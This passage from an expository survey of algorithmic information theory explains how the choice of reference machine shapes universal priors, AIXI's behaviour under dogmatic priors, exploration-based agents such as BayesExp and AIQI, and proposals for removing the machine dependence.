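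However, the guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose machine U can imitate machine V using a c-bit translation program and some extra running time. If the agent on U has limits large enough to cover V's programs with the translation added, it loses at most c bits more than the agent on V. The reverse guarantee would require the agent on V to have larger limits than the agent on U, and both conditions cannot hold at once.

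A cut-off also makes a bad choice of machine more serious. On machine B from the earlier example, "always 0" needs 40 bits, but an agent with the exact prior still recovers after its mistake at step 1,001. If the developer sets L at 30 instead, the agent has no program that prints zeros for ever, however much data it sees. Once no program on its list matches the zeros so far, it can't make a prediction. The developer can raise the limits as the data grow, but if a program raises them, the result is another computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence.

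### Networks trained on random programs

Running every short program is too slow to be useful, but a neural network can learn to imitate the result. Suppose a developer draws training sequences from many sources, each with a certain frequency, and trains a network to predict them with minimal log loss. The best predictor on such data is a mixture of the sources, with the training frequencies as prior weights, so the developer chooses the network's prior by choosing the data.

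Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with random programs as the sources. They built a universal machine, BrainPhoque, which has seven instructions. They ran each random program on it for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They then trained five kinds of network on the output, each in three sizes, with 64 million sequences per network. The training data therefore came from the reference machine itself, which they had designed partly to make sampling convenient.

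Larger networks predicted the programs' output better, and all the networks beat a loose benchmark calculated from the lengths of the programs. They did worse on longer programs. Because nobody can compute the ideal prediction for such data, the researchers also trained networks on a narrower family of sources for which the exact Bayesian prediction can be computed. On these sources, the largest of the transformers, the type of network behind current language models, matched the optimal predictor. But the transformers failed when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, while the LSTM, an older type of network, did better.

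Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better than chance on tasks they had never seen, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal, and that their machine may not give much probability to tasks people care about. To get more varied output, they changed the probability of each instruction in a random program, which raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. This kind of adjustment changes an ideal prior but leaves it universal, as does replacing the fair coin with another source of random bits. The theory therefore permits such adjustments but does not determine which one to make.

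Li and Teng show that a network that imitates a mixture very well on average can still predict particular sources badly. Suppose the mixture gives a fully predictable source a probability of 2^(−30), and gives some opening stretch of its output about the same probability. If we alter the predictor to answer "one half" for the ten million steps after this opening, its average log loss rises by only about 0.01 bits, because the opening almost never occurs in training. On that source, however, it makes ten million bad predictions. Li and Teng prove that the extra error on a single source can grow in proportion to 1/w, where w is the source's prior weight.

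If errors count in proportion to the training prior, the same flaw is negligible, because an average excess loss of 0.01 bits adds less than 0.01 to the expected total squared error. A developer who tests on cases drawn from their own prior can therefore see near-perfect performance and miss this kind of failure. Li and Teng suggest adding examples of important but rare tasks to the training data, which in Bayesian terms gives those tasks more prior weight.

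Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested how much the weights matter when computing power is limited. They used a universal machine similar to BrainPhoque and two transformers with random initial parameters. One transformer, the generator, writes programs, and the other, the learner, predicts their output. The generator earns a reward when the learner's response to a new sequence points in the same direction as its recent learning. This favours programs that the learner has not mastered but that build on what it has already learned.

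Neither network trained on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of text, images, speech and melodies improved as a power law in the amount of computation. Learners trained on programs drawn from a fixed universal prior over the same language improved much more slowly. In theory, both ways of weighting programs cover every computable pattern, and any difference between them is a constant, but that constant made a large difference at the scale of a real training run. The theory of universal priors did not supply the better weighting. Cowsik and colleagues chose a reward rule after trying several on a small scale, and they used prediction error on natural text and DNA to tune the training settings.

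### The simplicity bias of untrained networks

Networks also have a prior before training. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that training on random programs cannot fully explain why the DeepMind networks did well on new inputs, since many functions fit any set of training examples. The network or the training method must favour some of those functions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this preference on functions that take seven bits and return one bit, a case small enough to study closely. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. A function's share of these samples estimates its prior probability.

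Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so the stand-in was a formula based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns. The formula was applied to the string of a function's 128 outputs. In networks with the standard kind of bias, a function's prior probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity by this measure. The number of functions at each level of complexity grows as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one. If all functions were equally probable, almost every function drawn would be complex.

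The researchers could also weaken the bias by increasing the spread of the random parameters from 1 to 8. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest:

| Learner | Prior over functions | Result on the 64 unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Network with spread 1 | Nearly cancels the growth in the number of functions | Best on simple targets, poor on very complex ones |
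| Network with spread 8 | Favours simple functions, but too weakly to cancel the growth | Clearly worse on simple targets, poor on very complex ones |
| Unbiased choice among functions that fit | Equal for all functions | No better than chance |

About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given 64 training examples perfectly, so only the prior separates them, as with the long run of zeros. The network with spread 8 still gave the simplest functions around 10^25 times the average probability, but there were so many complex functions that it usually learned a complex one. Although the networks learned by gradient descent rather than Bayes' rule, a Bayesian calculation from the measured prior accurately predicted which functions they would learn.

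This is good evidence that a setting as technical as the spread of the starting parameters can determine whether a network learns at all. The link to universal priors is weaker. A short program can print a long, random-looking string that a Lempel–Ziv compressor cannot shorten. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that such compressors detect statistical repetition, and that a network's low prediction loss does not show that it weights programs by 2^(−|p|). Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, but those measures have to be computable too. For strings of only 128 bits, the program needed to translate between two ordinary programming languages can be longer than the whole range of complexities in the experiment, so such a function hardly has a single, well-defined Kolmogorov complexity.

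### Whether the ideal gives any guidance

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, it matters little that nobody can compute the universal prior, because developers can still judge real systems by how closely they approximate it.

Sterkenburg objects that every computable method approximates universal induction on some machine. For any predictor a developer favours, good or bad, there is a universal machine on which its code is the single bit 0 and the codes of all other predictors begin with a thousand 1s. If the developer excludes codes longer than 999 bits, only the favourite is left. It then counts as an approximation to a universal prior, since the full prior gradually replaces it as the limits rise. Calling a system an approximation to universal induction therefore gives no information about how it predicts.

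Sterkenburg thinks the advice to build better approximations is little better. It doesn't specify which of the infinitely many universal priors to approximate. It also gives no reason to prefer one approximation to another in the near term, because no computable version keeps the property that made the ideal attractive, success on every computable source. That leaves the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether so much mathematics was needed to reach it. He finds the results of Mingard and colleagues interesting as a description of one particular bias, but he sees no gain in calling that bias a proxy for Solomonoff's prior and would rather ask which kinds of data it suits.

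Ebtekar and colleagues think the ideal is informative. They argue that their regret theorem makes it a formal optimum in the limit of unlimited computation. Researchers can use it as a baseline to study where real systems fall short, and can aim for its regret bound in practice, at least against rivals that use far less computing power. Ebtekar and colleagues also think modern networks have moved closer to universal induction, though they say it is not yet known whether the networks' bias extends to all short programs.

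Sterkenburg's construction works because the developer picks the machine after seeing the predictor. If the developer fixes the machine and the limits in advance, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did, "a good approximation" has a definite meaning, and a network can fail to be one. To that extent the ideal gives guidance, including the useful advice that an agent with a large budget should cover the hypotheses of agents with smaller ones. But while a developer can use the ideal to measure how well a network imitates the prior for BrainPhoque, it doesn't show whether that prior was worth imitating. The comparison by Cowsik and colleagues suggests that, at the budgets they used, another prior over the same programs would have been a better choice.

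## How a prior can fix what an agent does

A predictor with a bad prior usually recovers, because its predictions don't affect what data it receives. But an agent's actions help determine what it observes, so if its prior makes it avoid an action, it may never get the evidence that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a universal prior can keep an agent following almost any fixed rule of behaviour in this way.

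### AIXI

The proofs are about AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 to extend Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action. At each time step, AIXI chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent, and it assigns a probability to each series of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions.

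AIXI predicts with a universal mixture of environments:

ξ(e | a) = Σ w_ν · ν(e | a), over all environments ν

Here a is the series of actions, e is the series of observations and rewards, and w_ν is the prior weight of environment ν. The weights come from a reference machine, as in Solomonoff's theory, except that the machine reads the agent's actions as well as a program.

The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a reward of 0.3 at every step has a value of 0.3. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in ξ. Like the universal prior, AIXI is not computable.

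By definition, then, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI's when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents this as AIXI's central guarantee. It adds that AIXI automatically solves the problem of how to divide its time between exploiting the actions it already rates highly and exploring others that might be better. AIXI needs no special rule for this because the value of a policy includes the later benefit of what the agent would learn by following it, but AIXI calculates that benefit from its prior.

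### Evidence that never arrives

Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Hutter that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. This property, called on-policy convergence, doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for actions the agent doesn't take.

In the earlier example of a possible switch after 1,000 steps, the agents on machines A and B disagreed completely about step 1,001, but both learned the answer from the next bit. Suppose they disagree instead about what happens if they open a door. An agent that expects disaster leaves the door shut, so nothing it observes is evidence about what opening it would do. The odds stay at their prior values, however long the agent runs.

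This can happen with an ordinary prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and spreads the rest over later starting points. Its discount factor is 0.9. At the first step, trying action 1 once and returning to action 0 if it fails has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

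Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is now worth at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. Action 0 reveals nothing about action 1, so this comparison never changes and the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts to give rewards at step 101, the agent misses half the available reward at every later step, even though it is acting optimally by its own prior.

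### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter constructed two universal priors that make AIXI behave much worse than this. The simpler one, the indifference prior, works on an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and U is an ordinary reference machine. The prior is built from a new machine that treats the first m bits of its program as a key, with one bit for each step. The new machine flips the agent's action at each step where the key bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the bit is 0. It then passes the resulting actions to U, along with the rest of the program.

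Fair coin tosses determine the key, so each action is equally likely to be the one that reaches U, whatever the agent does. In the resulting mixture, the first m rewards don't depend on the actions. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This prior is fairly easy to dismiss. The new machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, so for an agent with a lifetime of a million steps, even the simplest hypothesis needs a program of more than a million bits. The construction also stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

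### The dogmatic prior

The second construction needs far fewer bits. Choose any computable policy π, for instance "always take the first action", and any ordinary universal mixture ξ. Define an environment called hell as follows:

- While the agent follows π, hell produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them.
- From the first action that departs from π, hell gives a reward of 0 for ever.

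Then choose a small number ε and combine the two:

ξ′ = ½ · hell + (ε/2) · ξ

Hell is in the class of environments that AIXI considers, because π is computable. Every other environment in the class keeps a positive weight, at least ε/2 times its old one. So ξ′ is a universal mixture, and some reference machine produces it. Leike and Hutter call the prior behind it dogmatic, because the possibility of hell keeps the agent following π.

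Evidence cannot weaken that fear while the agent obeys. Let h be a history in which every action followed π. Hell and ξ give h the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies both of their weights by the same factor, and the posterior weight of hell is

½ · ξ(h) / (½ · ξ(h) + (ε/2) · ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

The probability ξ(h) cancels, so the result is the same for every such history, of any length.

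To decide what to do next, the agent compares two values. If it goes on following π, it expects the same reward from both parts of the mixture, namely the value of π in ξ. If it deviates, it gets 0 in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth at most

ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε

Whenever the value of π in ξ is above ε, obeying π is therefore the only optimal action.

With ε = 0.1, hell has a weight of 1/1.1, or 0.909, and the ordinary mixture has 0.091. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.091, even if the ordinary mixture assigns certainty to deviation leading to the maximum reward for ever. The agent will keep following any policy with a value above 0.1.

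Leike and Hutter also calculated how many bits each machine needs to imitate the other. The dogmatic machine needs −log ε bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. Ten bits are enough for ε = 0.001, and the prior can then keep the agent on any policy worth more than a thousandth of the maximum. The ordinary machine has to specify π and ε, which takes few bits if both are simple.

The result is much more serious than a loose bound on prediction. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reconciles Leike and Hutter's findings with Solomonoff's guarantees by correctly observing that the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large. Here, though, the bound is hardly larger than usual, because the dogmatic agent can never lose more than about 4 bits compared with an agent that uses the ordinary machine. While the dogmatic agent obeys, the two mixtures make identical predictions about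 what it will see next, so a developer who checked only the agent's forecasts of its own observations would find nothing wrong.

### A dogmatic agent at a slot machine

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Suppose arm A pays 1 on 30% of pulls and arm B pays 1 on 90%. The agent has a dogmatic prior for "always pull A", with ε = 0.1, and has pulled A a thousand times. Its estimate of A's payout is now close to 0.3.

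Suppose also that, under the ordinary mixture, all payout rates for B from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A patient agent can try B for a while and then keep whichever arm is better, which gives an expected reward of about 0.55.

| | Value in the ordinary mixture | Value in hell | Value to the dogmatic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Try B | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 |

An agent with the ordinary mixture tries B, but the dogmatic agent does so only if its estimate for A falls to about 0.05. While it avoids B, it loses an average of 0.6 per pull.

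A single winning pull of B would refute hell, which gives that outcome a probability of zero. If a pure predictor with the agent's prior watched someone else win on B, it would lose about 3.5 bits more than the ordinary mixture and agree with it from then on. The agent needs the same evidence but doesn't get it, because it never pulls B.

The same method works for other tasks. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3, which is enough for a dogmatic prior to enforce it, even though random guessing would average 1/2. The argument applies to any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include environments that react to its actions, if the developer can set the weights freely. It does not depend on Turing machines.

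No developer would write down a dogmatic prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard both of their machines as unnatural. But the existence of these machines means that AIXI can have no general guarantee like the invariance theorem for prediction. The example from Cohen and colleagues also suggests that a mild form of the same problem can arise even when the developer hasn't rigged the prior.

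### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

Several theorems had seemed to show that AIXI was optimal in an objective sense. One uses a score that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a formal measure of intelligence. A policy's Legg–Hutter intelligence is the average of its values in all environments, weighted by a universal prior, and so equals its value in ξ. AIXI has the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same reference machine.

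If the machines differ, AIXI can get almost any score. Some computable policies score nearly as low as possible on a given test, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow one of them. We can also keep AIXI the same and change the test. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. If the test gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any chosen margin, there is also a machine on which a policy of doing nothing scores within that margin of the maximum.

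AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. Any rival that does better than a policy π in some environment must choose a different action from π after some history. Another environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so π is Pareto optimal. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because it only has to store one history and one action.

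AIXI is still guaranteed the highest expected reward under its own prior, as *From AGI to ASI* states, but the same is true of the dogmatic agent that never pulls arm B. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine, though they accept that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

### Where Bayesian agents do learn to act well

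The negative results depend on permanent punishment being possible, and a developer can choose a prior that excludes it. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The process is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. If an agent's prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes, and the agent looks further and further ahead over time, its policy converges to the optimal one. None of the environments it considers possible can punish it permanently, and the reward it temporarily loses by experimenting becomes small compared with the future reward it takes into account.

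Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, recall a more general theorem that Hutter proved in 2002. If some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment in a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class does so too. No policy can do this for the class of all computable environments, so the theorem doesn't help AIXI. To use results like these, a developer has to give up the universal prior's main attraction, which is that it rules out almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an agent designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in the real world, where some mistakes are irreversible.

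A very short horizon helps with sequence prediction, where AIXI succeeds whatever its prior if it cares only about its next reward. For example, suppose the policy gets every third bit right. Once the agent has learned that the policy's next guess will be wrong, it expects almost no reward for obeying, so it loses almost nothing by guessing differently. With a longer horizon, hell would also take away the rewards for later correct guesses. A short horizon does not help in the bandit, because arm A gives a reward of 0.3 on the next pull and the agent values B at no more than 0.091, so even an agent that looks one step ahead stays with A.

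### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter attribute the prior's lasting influence to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than later ones has to start exploiting before it knows much, so it relies on its prior. If it doesn't explore enough, the prior's biases remain. The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior.

The standard for success is asymptotic optimality. An agent's shortfall is the gap between the value of its policy and the best value still achievable from its present position. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter distinguish a strong version, in which the shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class, from a weak version, in which only its average over time does. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in this sense, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it isn't.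 Several modified agents do better:

| Agent | How it explores | Shortfall in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Seeks information for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount | Average tends to zero |
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again | Average tends to zero |
| Inq | Explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain | Tends to zero, with suitable discounting |
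| AIQI | Takes a random action with a small constant probability | Eventually stays below a chosen margin |

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, exploits the way AIXI does but adds a rule for when to explore. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), the agent calculates at every step how much information it could gain by exploring, measured by how far it expects its posterior to move. If this exceeds a threshold, the agent stops pursuing reward and follows the most informative policy for an effective horizon, which is roughly the stretch of future it cares about. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

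At the slot machine, the dogmatic agent gives hell a probability of 0.909, which leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about whether hell is real. A run of pulls on B would almost settle the question, so BayesExp makes those pulls once its threshold is below about 0.44 bits. Thompson sampling also tries B, because about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary mixture, and B is the better arm in some of those environments. The long-run guarantees hold for every reference machine, though a bad prior can make the agent wait a long time for them.

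AIQI is the newest of the four. Kim and Lee designed it to work without a model of the environment, by directly predicting how much reward will follow each action. To keep the shortfall below ε, they require a rate of random actions no higher than ε(1 − γ)/10, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is at most one step in 10,000. They also prove the corresponding result for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, provided it also takes occasional random actions. The randomness is essential because, by an earlier theorem they cite, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee that the shortfall stays below a margin smaller than 1/4.

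Their proof still assumes that the prior has a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own future rewards. That distribution depends on how the agent will behave. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device.

### Other agents and self-prediction

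The dogmatic prior also causes problems when Bayesian agents interact. Each agent is part of the other's environment, so each can have a prior in which departing from some habit leads to disaster. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), no one can therefore prove any meaningful convergence result for Bayesian agents in an unknown multi-agent environment without extra assumptions about the prior.

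*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves positive results for two cases. When the players know the rules of a game that they repeat forever, Bayesian players with suitable priors come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Players who know the rules can't believe in a hell that the game doesn't contain. When the players don't know the game, the proof needs players that use Thompson sampling instead of Bayes-optimal play.

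Some recent agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so that they can treat themselves as part of the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if such agents' hypotheses contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs. This standard, too, depends on what each agent believes.

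In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses Solomonoff's prior to predict actions and observations as a single sequence. In their test environment, each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule, even though its data include every case. An adversary has to choose these actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. The agent does learn every deterministic environment if its predictions are rescaled to sum to one at each step.

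*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to goals other than reward. Some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, and in one version the agent assumes the worst about what follows. Wyeth and Hutter prove that optimal policies exist for a wide range of goals, but these policies are optimal only relative to the agent's own mixture. They also note that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for agents this general.

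### The price of exploration

Leike's dissertation, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes asymptotic optimality as the only nontrivial and objective standard for agents in general environments. It also warns that the standard gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, which are situations with low rewards and no way out. Once the agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so none falls short of the best available. To meet the standard, an agent even has to explore the traps, in case they contain something valuable. BayesExp therefore takes actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward.

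Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly optimal agent has to repeat every computable course of action infinitely often, provided the opportunity keeps coming up and the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever. Suppose the agent gave up a dangerous course of action after trying it ten times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the maximum reward forever once the agent tries an eleventh time. In that environment the agent's shortfall would never disappear. If one of those courses of action has a fixed chance of destroying the agent, then with probability one the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which they count as incapacitation. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

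Random exploration has the same effect. Suppose one of AIQI's two actions is always fatal, and the agent takes a random action once in 10,000 steps. It will survive for 20,000 steps on average, no matter how sure it is that the action is fatal.

The proof by Cohen and colleagues nearly reverses the reasoning behind the dogmatic prior. The dogmatic agent never deviates because one deviation might lead to hell, while the asymptotically optimal agent never stops exploring because one more try might lead to heaven. Both possibilities are in the class of all computable environments. If arm B destroyed any agent that pulled it, the dogmatic agent would be right to avoid it and BayesExp would be destroyed. Pulling arm A can't show which case the agent is in, so something other than the agent's experience has to determine how much risk is worth taking. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable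 for AIXI to stop exploring when, given its prior and observations, the risk seems too great.

An agent called Mentee never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the actions. Mentee provably earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, eventually, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But if the mentor never pulls arm B, an agent with a dogmatic prior may never pull it either.

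## Attempts to remove the choice of machine

An agent's forecasts and actions can depend on the reference machine, so developers would benefit from a rule for picking it. Rathmanner and Hutter say that Turing's work made possible an "essentially objective measure of simplicity", but they note that there are infinitely many universal machines, one for each way of encoding a Turing machine as a string. To get a single measure, a developer has to pick one of these machines or find a way to combine them.

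### Letting the machines rank one another

Müller tried to derive a ranking from the machines themselves, starting from the observation that rigged machines, such as his own with a million random bits built in, are hard to imitate. Suppose each universal machine U had a weight μ(U) that reflected how easily other machines imitate it. Then an average over all of them would not depend on any machine in particular:

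P(s) = Σ μ(U) · P_U(s), over all universal machines U

Here P_U(s) is the probability that U prints the string s when its input is random. The developer doesn't supply the weights, which have to satisfy an equation of their own:

μ(U) = Σ μ(V) · P_V(U), over all universal machines V

P_V(U) is the probability that V imitates U when its input is random. A machine therefore has a large weight if machines with large weights often imitate it. (Google's original ranking of web pages used the same kind of equation.)

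Each machine's weight is the share of time a random walk would spend at it. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads one random bit. From then on it behaves like some machine, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk follows that bit. Müller hoped that the shares would settle to values that did not depend on the starting machine. Such a set of values is called a stationary distribution.

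With only two machines, the method works as intended. Suppose a rigged machine always leads to an ordinary one, and the ordinary one leads back about once in a million steps. The walk then spends about a millionth of its time at the rigged machine, so that machine hardly affects the average.

Over all universal machines, however, the walk never settles. Müller proves this by constructing a machine M₁ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block contains only zeros, M₁ passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine, so M₁ is itself universal. Otherwise it goes on to the next block. With each block it gets through, it becomes a slightly different machine, because the output it would print if the input ended there gets longer. A random block of i bits has a probability of 1 − 2^(−i) of containing at least one 1, so the probability of getting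 through every block is

1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.289

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 28% chance of moving through new machines for ever without returning. Since the walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine, the long-run share of time spent at each machine is zero, so there is no stationary distribution. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it keeps producing modified copies of itself.

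Excluding machines like M₁ doesn't solve the problem, because the developer then has to choose which set of machines to keep. Some smaller sets do have a stationary distribution, though Müller knows of no interesting example. His second argument explains why no set is uniquely natural. Any computable, reversible relabelling of output strings can be applied to every machine. The relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals did, so weights based only on imitation must be the same for a machine and its relabelled version. If a set contains infinitely many relabelled versions of each of its machines, those versions would all need the same weight, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to one. If a set leaves some versions out, the relabelled set is just as natural.

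Machine B from the earlier example is a relabelled version of machine A, with every output bit after the thousandth flipped. A method like Müller's therefore provides no reason to give A more weight than B, or to expect a 0 rather than a 1 at step 1,001.

Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail too, because relabelling the strings amounts to renaming the things they describe. For example, a physicist who encodes the state of a box of gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and neither order is the correct one. This is an argument rather than a theorem. It is strong against any method based only on how machines relate to one another, but weaker against a rule that uses outside information, such as which encodings people use.

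### Requiring short translations

Leike and Hutter call Müller's attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, and discuss a simpler rule that Hutter suggested in 2005. Under this rule, the developer accepts a machine only if a trusted reference machine can imitate it with a short program. A stricter version also requires that the machine can imitate the reference machine with a short program. Both versions are meant to limit the bias anyone can introduce by choosing a machine that gives strange hypotheses very short programs.

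The table shows how well this works for the machines discussed so far. The entry "few" is correct assuming the enforced policy, the number ε and the agent's lifetime are simple to describe.

| Machine under test | Bits an ordinary machine needs to imitate it | Bits it needs to imitate an ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Has a million random bits built in | About 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of a million steps | Few | 1,000,000 |
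| Dogmatic prior for a simple policy, with ε = 0.1 | Few | 4 |
| Machine B | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 |

With a limit of a few hundred bits, the one-way rule excludes only the machine with the built-in string. The two-way rule also excludes the indifference prior, but a dogmatic prior and machine B satisfy both rules. A much lower limit might exclude them, but it would also exclude many ordinary programming languages. *Realism about the external world* concedes that a "small" constant has no mathematical definition and relies on researchers' shared understanding of the word.

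Leike and Hutter themselves object that the rule only moves the choice back to the trusted machine. The two-way rule has the further weakness of being symmetric, so it can show that A and B are close but not which of them is unusual. A developer who trusted B would accept A as a minor variant and still expect the switch at step 1,001.

Comparing machines by their longest translations to and from others cannot replace a trusted machine, because there is no limit to how long any machine's translations can be. For any machine, we can build another that ignores its input unless it begins with a billion zeros, and that therefore needs more than a billion bits to imitate anything. The number of zeros can be as large as we like. Only an average could distinguish between machines, and an average requires weights on the machines, which is what Müller was looking for. Counting the states and symbols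 in a machine's table measures its size without any translation, but the table is written in Turing's notation. A developer who described computation in another notation would count something else and could get a different ranking.

Familiar programming languages form a cluster with fairly short translations between them, and a developer who chooses one of them avoids machines with huge strings built in. But there are infinitely many such clusters, including the same languages with every output bit after the thousandth flipped.

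### Averaging over all machines

A developer who cannot choose between machines might give each of them some probability and let the data decide. Nathan Young develops this idea in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. His agent has a hyperprior, which is a prior over priors, with a weight H(U) for every universal machine U:

P_H(x) = Σ H(U) · P_U(x), over all universal machines U

This is Müller's average, except that the developer supplies the weights. After seeing a sequence x, the agent multiplies each weight H(U) by P_U(x), as Bayes' rule requires, so machines that predicted x well count for more when it predicts the next sequence.

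Young wanted to model how language models learn from a collection of separate documents. An ordinary universal prior applies to one long sequence. A developer can join the documents into one sequence, but their order may then suggest patterns that are not there. Young's scheme treats each document as a new sequence and carries over only the weights on the machines, so the order of the documents makes no difference.

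Suppose an agent's hyperprior H gives weight 1/2 each to machines A and B, and the agent sees a hundred separate streams of zeros, each running well past step 1,000. A needs about 20 bits for each stream and B about 40. An agent that restarted with A for each stream would lose about 2,000 bits in total, and one that restarted with B about 4,000. The agent with the hyperprior would lose at most about 2,001, because starting with half its weight on A adds one bit. After the first complete stream, it favours A by about a million to one. In general, Young proves that the agent's total regret relative to any machine U is at most −log H(U), however many sequences it sees.

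In this sense, an agent can learn its own prior. But Young also proves that the agents he describes have the same class of priors as ordinary universal agents.

One half of the proof is mostly routine. A universal prior is a weighted average of hypotheses, so an average of universal priors is also one. If one machine gives a hypothesis a weight of 0.01 and another gives it 0.03, an equal mixture of the two gives it 0.02. The combined weights are positive, and a program can approximate them from below, so by the correspondence that Wood and his colleagues proved, the mixture is the prior of a single universal machine.

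For the other half, we have to write an arbitrary universal prior ξ as an average that includes every universal machine. Let c be any average of this kind. Because c is itself one of the hypotheses in ξ, it has some positive weight there. Choose a number δ smaller than that weight, subtract δ · c from ξ, and rescale what remains. Every hypothesis still has a positive weight, so the result is another universal prior, ξ′, and

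ξ = (1 − δ) · ξ′ + δ · c

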